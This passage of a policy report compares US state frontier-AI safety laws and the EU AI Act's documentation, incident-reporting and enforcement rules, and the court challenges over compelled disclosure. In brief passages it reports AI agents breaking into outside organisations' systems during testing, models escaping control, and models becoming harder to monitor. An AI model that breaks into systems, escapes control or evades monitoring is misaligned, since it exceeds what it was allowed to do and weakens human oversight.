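The deadline's starting point may matter as much as its length. If the clock started only once a company had reached a firm conclusion, the company could delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. The New York and Illinois statutes prevent this. A company that operates in all three states will probably have to report to each within 72 hours, since California officials would have reason to ask why it told New York officials first.

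In all three states, a developer must report faster when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. It has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

The reports can contain little detail. The states' reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, but none of the acts requires it to. An official who reads the first filing might therefore know that a model escaped control but not how, or whether the company has fixed the problem.

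Members of the public can report incidents too. Officials must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Company-written rules with legal force

The laws work mainly by having a company write its own rules and letting the state punish it for breaking them. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The laws set no maximum level of risk, name no test that a model must pass, and do not require a regulator to approve the framework. But once the framework is in force, a developer that fails to follow it commits a violation, even if nobody has been harmed.

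Suppose one developer promises to have an outside laboratory test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. If it releases a model without first running that test, an attorney general can compare the test and release dates and bring a case. A second developer promises to use outside experts "where appropriate". It can skip the same test with little legal risk, because the attorney general would have to prove that using experts was appropriate. Enforcing these promises therefore makes precise ones legally riskier and gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to remove them.

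Other pressures discourage vagueness. A framework must address all ten topics to comply, and customers and journalists can compare the wording of different frameworks. New York's requirement for detail may also raise the standard everywhere, since a company is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. How detailed the frameworks are will depend largely on whether an attorney general is willing to sue over a vague one.

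A developer can also change its rules. It could weaken an inconvenient commitment before releasing a model and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. This is still an improvement on voluntary promises, which a company could abandon without explanation. But the law binds a developer only to its current framework, which may differ from the version the public last read.

The second part of the mechanism bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to the documents the acts require, so both could apply to a blog post or an executive's interview. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

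This ban supplies the rule against lying that Grossman's model depends on. But the California law does little to help outsiders detect a lie. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

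### Redaction and public records

All three acts allow a developer to redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

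On these grounds, a developer may remove a passage that could help either criminals or a competitor. The developer makes the first decision itself, and nothing in the California or New York acts requires it to send the state the full text for comparison. An attorney general could challenge a redaction in court as unnecessary, but would first have to suspect a problem with a passage that nobody outside the company had read.

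The duty to explain redactions is also easy to avoid, because it applies only when a company removes something it has written. Since the transparency report need only contain summaries, a developer can leave out an awkward detail without having to redact or justify anything. Readers might therefore learn more from a report with several redactions than from one with none.

California also exempts confidential incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblower reports from its Public Records Act, which lets journalists and citizens request government documents. The Legislature justified this by finding that publication could endanger people or hamper officials responding to an incident. That is a plausible reason to withhold an attack method, but the exemption covers the whole report, including the company's name and the date, which would rarely help an attacker.

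New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its equivalent law, but the exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a journalist's lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover those reports. Illinois adds unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers to its list of exempt records.

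California officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. The clause does not mention internal-use summaries, which a separate clause restricts to staff with a specific need to know. New York's office may share both kinds of document with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that the office use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

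The public will get only annual reports with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois' from 2029. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because few companies train models of this size. If only one incident occurs in a year, any useful detail may identify the developer, so officials may publish little more than a count.

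### Penalties and enforcement

In California, a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the New York or Illinois act, though all three acts leave other legal claims intact.

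For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. One such fine would not deter a developer that expected to gain tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model a few weeks early. But none of the acts specifies how to count violations, and the total could become significant if each day or each false statement counted separately. The threat of a public lawsuit, in which the company might have to hand over internal documents, probably matters more than the fine.

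New York has prepared more visibly for enforcement than the other states. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 10 November the office opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

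The state uses registration to learn which companies it regulates and whom to call. A developer must give its business names, addresses and three contacts. If it is privately held, it must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if the information changes.

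In New York and Illinois, a large developer must hold a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The specific fine for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. Registered companies also share the cost of running the programme, which gives the regulator funding outside the ordinary state budget. California's act has no registration system or levy of this kind.

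### Who checks the company's account

Legislators dropped third-party audit requirements from the California and New York bills before they became law. California requires a company to describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors and to disclose in its transparency report how far they were involved, but the company could truthfully report that they were not involved at all. Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from companies' own documentation to independent verification.

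From 1 January 2028, every large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, although it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

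The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit covers compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. The auditor can compare a published document with the original and judge whether the redactions were necessary, a chance that no official in the three states automatically gets. But the state receives only a redacted audit report, and the developer makes those redactions too. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not directly test whether the company reported every incident it should have.

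The auditor checks whether a company followed its own rules and does not have to judge whether those rules would prevent a catastrophe. A developer with a weak framework and excellent records should therefore pass, while one with an ambitious framework might have to publish a deviation after missing a single deadline. The audit makes the company's account more reliable, but it also gives developers another reason to promise less.

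The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year. The ban on financial interests stops auditors from owning shares in the developer, but they can still hope to be rehired, and the act doesn't require companies to rotate auditors. The Illinois audit report must disclose such a conflict, but the experiment by Cain and colleagues suggests that disclosure may not protect readers from it.

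It is also unclear who could do the audits. The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but there is little agreement on how to audit a frontier developer. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the field had about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise before the 2028 start date.

California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly says that a developer does not have to undergo an audit to build or deploy a model in the state, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a mandate.

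SB 813 tells California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A company has some incentive to use one voluntarily, because an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues the company for harm. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors by 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not audit compliance with state law.

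Both bills were weakened before they became law. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed amendments in August that removed a proposed standards commission and the power to develop minimum safety standards from SB 813. It still opposed the bills, and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported its objection that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. The drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an early version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, while the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. Because the field has so few experts, an auditor could still use the audit to impress a company that might later hire them.

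### Choices that the statutes leave open

In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues identify three early choices that will shape how California's law works: which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. The law gives the state more power over some of these choices than others.

Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers can apply a compute threshold in advance because they plan their training runs, but outsiders would struggle to verify the result because the law doesn't require developers to publish their compute. The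 department can only advise, so a new threshold would require new legislation.

California has even less control over detail. Its act lets the Office of Emergency Services write regulations that accept equivalent federal incident rules in place of the state's, but gives it no general power to specify what a good framework contains. To do that, the state would have to rely on guidance, lawsuits or new legislation. New York's office has broader authority. It can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident or the submission of frameworks to the office. New York could therefore require more detailed incident reports without passing another law. Spangler reported that Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". This would probably need new legislation, because the additional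 powers in the act concern reporting and publication.

Sorting incident reports will also be difficult. If officials treat every filing as urgent, minor or mistaken reports could distract them from a dangerous one, especially once members of the public start to file their own. But if they wait for a pattern, they may miss the first sign of a problem that several developers share. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These needs are connected because an office that can't test a model has to judge an incident largely from the developer's short statement.

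## The EU AI Act's documentation duties

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must keep a detailed technical file on each general-purpose AI model it releases and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces these rules. The public sees far less. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that companies can meet most of the requirements through internal and confidential documents. The main exception is a public summary of the content used to train the model.

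### Two tiers of models

The duties apply to "providers", the companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

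Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate other models because of their abilities or reach. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws and applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

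Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission may hear about a model before its training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

### The four duties in Article 53

Article 53 imposes four main duties on providers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out in full.

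A provider must write and update technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which, according to Taylor Wessing's summary, include the computing resources used for training, the training time and the energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, the annex also requires a detailed account of the evaluations and of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Only the AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation.

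The provider must also give companies that want to build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The list in Annex XII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and its release date. These companies could help hold the provider accountable, because they have a commercial reason to notice gaps and can take their business elsewhere. But the annex doesn't list evaluation results, so a company building a medical chatbot might have to negotiate for them.

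The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect website owners' opt-outs from data mining. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish this policy.

Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template. The template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data (material generated by other AI models). For scraped material, the provider must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of data collected, according to PYMNTS. According to Slaughter and May, licensed data requires less disclosure, and the provider must post the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the model's EU release. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

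A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights and key technical details, doesn't have to produce the technical file or the information for customers. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk.

### A fictional model on the Commission's form

Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote this voluntary code, which came out in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that doesn't follow the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

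The transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which shows who each entry is for. Suppose a company called Northgate has trained a model called Calder, which has 410 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Training took 100 days and used 3.2 × 10^25 operations and 16 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last column of the table shows what Northgate would have to publish in its training summary.

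| Information about Calder | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on it | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and EU release date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters | 4.1 × 10^11 | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion | No |
| Training compute | 3.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | No | No |
| Amount of training data | 1.6 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | No | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Training time | 100 days | 3–6 months | No | No |
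| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for key design choices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes | No |

The columns for officials show what they can request. Northgate must give customers the information meant for them without waiting for a request, but it sends the AI Office nothing from the form until the office requests it and states a legal basis and purpose. Northgate could therefore fill in the whole form without any official reading it. The office may request only the entries strictly necessary for its task, and national authorities must make their requests through the office.

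The entries can also be brief. The recommended length is 400 words for the training process, 200 for the reasons behind the main design choices and 20 for the model's architecture. The form has no entry for safety test results. A model like Calder exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, so under the Code its test results go into a separate report.

### What confidentiality trades away

The confidentiality rules of Article 78 apply to everything officials obtain under Article 53. Officials and the outside experts who work for them must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They must also secure the data they collect and delete it once they no longer need it.

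This makes it reasonable to demand exact figures from Northgate, which would resist giving them to its competitors, and may also make the company more candid about its weaknesses.

However, very few people can spot a mistake, so the arrangement depends heavily on the competence of the AI Office. A novelist who suspects that Northgate trained Calder on pirated books can't compare the public summary with the confidential file. An academic can't point out that a test was badly designed if only the AI Office has seen it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the office is doing its job, because they don't know what it requested or whether anyone there understood the answer.

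### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, as Fortune (2026) reported. Harmful manipulation has no direct counterpart in the US states' definition of catastrophic risk.

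The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns these duties into specific documents. A company writes a safety framework that includes its criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. By the time it releases a model, it must also submit a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The report includes the results of the company's risk assessments and any reports from independent evaluators. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

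The chapter's publication requirements are much weaker. Companies commit to publishing summaries of the framework and model reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. California residents therefore have a stronger claim to see a large developer's framework than EU residents do, although EU officials receive more information than Californian officials. In practice, EU residents can also read any framework that a company publishes for California.

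The documentation duties are weak on internal use. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the rules on general-purpose models don't cover a model that a company develops and uses only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If the company releases a model, the report must describe how it has used that model to develop and oversee other models. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither the Code nor California's law specifies what information about internal use a developer should give.

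The Code also sets deadlines for an initial report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the incident led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

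The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Officials should learn from these follow-ups what went wrong and whether the company fixed it, which a first report under the US state laws doesn't have to include. However, the deadlines come from the Code. Article 55 itself only requires providers to report "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't signed the Code could defend a slower schedule.

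### Who signed the Code

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. The Commission had offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The US government had raised a similar objection to a draft. The Code does contain details that the Act doesn't, such as specific deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can avoid them by showing that it complies with the Act in another way. Because Meta didn't sign, it had to persuade the Commission that its own methods were adequate.

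Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and attacked the copyright provisions as overreach. Blankvoort and colleagues note that it therefore did not sign the Transparency chapter either.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be €300 million, far more than California's $1 million penalty.

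The EU AI Office's power to inspect models may be more important than the fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand technical access to a model, including its source code, if a company's answers are insufficient. An agency with that power doesn't have to settle for a briefing like the one CISA accepted on Claude Mythos Preview. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but the company was still free to refuse then.

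The office may struggle to use these powers fully. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Those staff have to follow dozens of models from companies with far more specialists.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies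 received questions about copyright. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored its informal enquiries.

These requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Commission's public tone soon hardened, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

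The Commission faced its first serious test over the summer, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

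The cases may depend on an exemption for research. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act doesn't cover testing. If they are right, a company could have to give the EU a full report on a model that harms someone after release but not on one that escapes during a test. The Commission might reply that Article 55 requires a company to protect a model it has already released, and that testing a new version doesn't suspend that duty. No court ruling supports either argument yet.

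While the AI Office was preparing for enforcement, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU technology rules. The amendments postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, including the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, which now applies from December 2027. The official text of Article 53 as of 27 July 2026 shows no amendments, and enforcement for general-purpose models began on its original date.

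### What the training-data summaries contain

Because the summaries are public, outsiders can judge whether companies take the duty seriously. Blankvoort and colleagues devised 242 checks covering the template and how easily a reader can find and use the document. They rated the summaries on each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gave more weight to the most important information.

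In January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish training-data summaries took effect, researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller providers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4's document scored 33% and 25%. Where the template called for information about publicly available training data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all laws on personal information.

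The scores have limits. One researcher graded each document and another checked the result, so the lack of recorded disagreement isn't strong evidence that independent graders would give the same scores. The researchers also counted optional fields as mandatory to reward extra effort, so a mediocre score doesn't prove a breach of the law. A high score doesn't always mean that readers learn a lot. Bria 3.2 scored 95% for usefulness, but its developer used only licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data.

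Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the researchers work, counted 39 in early August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, although 46 other models still seemed to lack one. The timing suggests that companies published to avoid fines, but some of the increase comes from new models and longer searching.

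Quality did not improve in the same way. Of the 64 summaries graded by December, only six earned an A or A+ for transparency, all from four European organisations. Summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview got a C and a D+. Signing the Code seems to have made little difference. xAI rejected the Transparency chapter but scored slightly higher for usefulness than OpenAI, which accepted it.

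The lab's August review explains the low grades. No provider had named the websites it crawled, even though the template requires this. Most said they used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, so readers couldn't tell which pages it included. Google covered whole families of models in single documents. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations.

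### Burden, trade secrets and vagueness

Companies' complaint that these duties take too much work is hard to accept for the training summary. The template is six pages long, and volunteers and public research projects have completed it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article for Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded laboratories should therefore be able to complete it too. Small projects have some advantages, since they release fewer models and often use well-documented public data. Their success is also weak evidence about the work required for the evaluations and model reports that only providers of the most advanced models must produce.

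The objection about trade secrets has more force, because a precise list of sources could help a competitor copy an expensive dataset. The Act already makes large concessions to this objection, since the public learns only which of three size bands a text dataset falls into, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar division for internal use, with general summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted reviewers. This division protects a company from its rivals only if the AI Office can keep its files secure, and an archive of many companies' technical secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

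Those concessions lead to the opposite complaint, that the summaries are too vague to be useful. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the AI Office for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures. A French government advisory report, CSPLA (2024), had argued before the template appeared that the Act doesn't rule out a list of the protected works a company used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem a specification gap: a law is meant to help people enforce their rights but doesn't require disclosure of the information they would need. A novelist needs to know whether a particular book was in the training data, and even a perfect list of the most-scraped domains might not reveal that. An alternative is to let people query the dataset for a specific work, which would help the novelist without exposing the rest of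 the data.

More detail would be of limited use if nobody could verify it. Shen and colleagues explain that descriptions of training data are very hard to check by studying the finished model, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission won't audit the disclosed content, though it can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel. Uuk summarises an open letter in which civil society groups raise the same concern about models with systemic risk. They argue that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

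Some of the vagueness can be fixed without new law or technology. The template already requires providers to name the domains they scraped most, and the AI Office can check whether they have done so from the published document alone.

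## Legal challenges over speech, trade secrets and federal power

In the United States, a developer can ask a court to strike down a disclosure law. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. A law that requires a safety framework makes a company write and publish something it might have preferred to keep private, so a judge may have to decide whether the state's reason for requiring it is good enough.

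The kind of speech determines how strong the state's justification must be. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and it usually loses. Commercial speech, which is roughly advertising and other information about a sale, normally gets intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980). The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

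Courts can apply an easier First Amendment test, set out in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), to required disclosures about a product. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this, reasoning that a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding facts from customers. The information must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", and the duty must be reasonably related to a substantial state interest and not unduly burdensome.

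The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has extended this test to disclosure rules with purposes other than preventing deception, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) point out in a brief defending a California AI law. In one of the cases they cite, the court let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about exposure to radio waves.

### The limits of the lenient test

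In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. It added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long allowed.

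*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. The Ninth Circuit held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. It accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but found that the law also forced companies to reveal their opinions on politically contested categories that the state had chosen. It therefore applied strict scrutiny.

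A safety framework contains both descriptions of practice and opinions. A statement that a developer tests whether every model can help with biological weapons describes its own practice, much like a platform's statement of its existing policy. But a framework must also explain how the developer decides that an ability is dangerous, and the developer must justify any material change, so both duties require it to give opinions and reasons. A developer that considers AI catastrophe far-fetched could argue that California has again chosen the categories and made companies discuss them in the state's terms.

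California could reply, with good reason, that the act lets a developer write that the risk is low, and that how to stop a product from killing 50 people is a less partisan question than what counts as hate speech. Preventing mass deaths is also a compelling interest, so the state might win even under strict scrutiny, though it would have to defend each of the ten required topics. The public sections on internal use look more vulnerable because disclosure can't inform a customer's purchase when a model isn't for sale, so the state would have to rely on public safety.

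A duty to file incident reports should be easier to defend in court, because the reports consist mostly of brief facts and go confidentially to officials. That confidentiality also makes them nearly useless to journalists.

### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets.

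Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get permission to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court asked how much confidentiality the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking of the company's property. From 1978, companies had notice under the law that the EPA might disclose such data, so a company that applied anyway had accepted disclosure as a condition of the permit.

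However, states can't attach just any condition to the right to sell a product. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and allowed officials to publish the lists if that could benefit public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit blocked the law as an unconstitutional taking. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* partly because Massachusetts offered the companies nothing in return except permission to keep selling a legal product.

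A developer would struggle to bring a trade secret claim against the three frontier laws, because they let it redact trade secrets. The claim would be stronger if a state overrode a redaction and published, for example, the details of a training method.

Trade-secret law protects owners from their competitors, so it does not cover a passage that would help a terrorist but has no commercial value. Commercial loss gives the public the weakest reason for secrecy, yet it has a constitutional claim behind it, while protection against attackers depends on legislators including it in the law.

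### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 has tested both arguments. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law has no size threshold and covers systems released since January 2022. The summary must address twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The law has no penalty of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

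xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company argued that AB 2013 compelled its speech, took its property without compensation and was too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

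Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. xAI had argued that California wanted to influence its models' political views, but he saw nothing in the law's text to support that. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

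Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. That choice makes the ruling less favourable to California than the result suggests. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but had not shown that it was likely to. This was partly because of the company's evidence, which he criticised for "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company that named a specific secret and explained how a summary would expose it might do better.

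Bernal also thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. That was enough to deny an injunction, but it is very weak evidence that consumers do use them. Because a court judges the state's power and reasons, it can uphold a disclosure law that benefits hardly anyone or strike down one that was working well.

Under intermediate scrutiny, a court can consider whether the disclosures are useful. Bernal expected that further litigation might show that general summaries have "limited utility" for important decisions. xAI could cite evidence such as the poor grades that the AI Accountability Lab gave to most European training summaries. If California accepts vague summaries, it reduces the burden on companies and the threat to their secrets, but it has more trouble proving that the law achieves anything.

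xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it asked for strict scrutiny and argued that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replied that it wanted only general descriptions and that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret that the law would expose. The state may find this defence hard to abandon if it later wants more detail.

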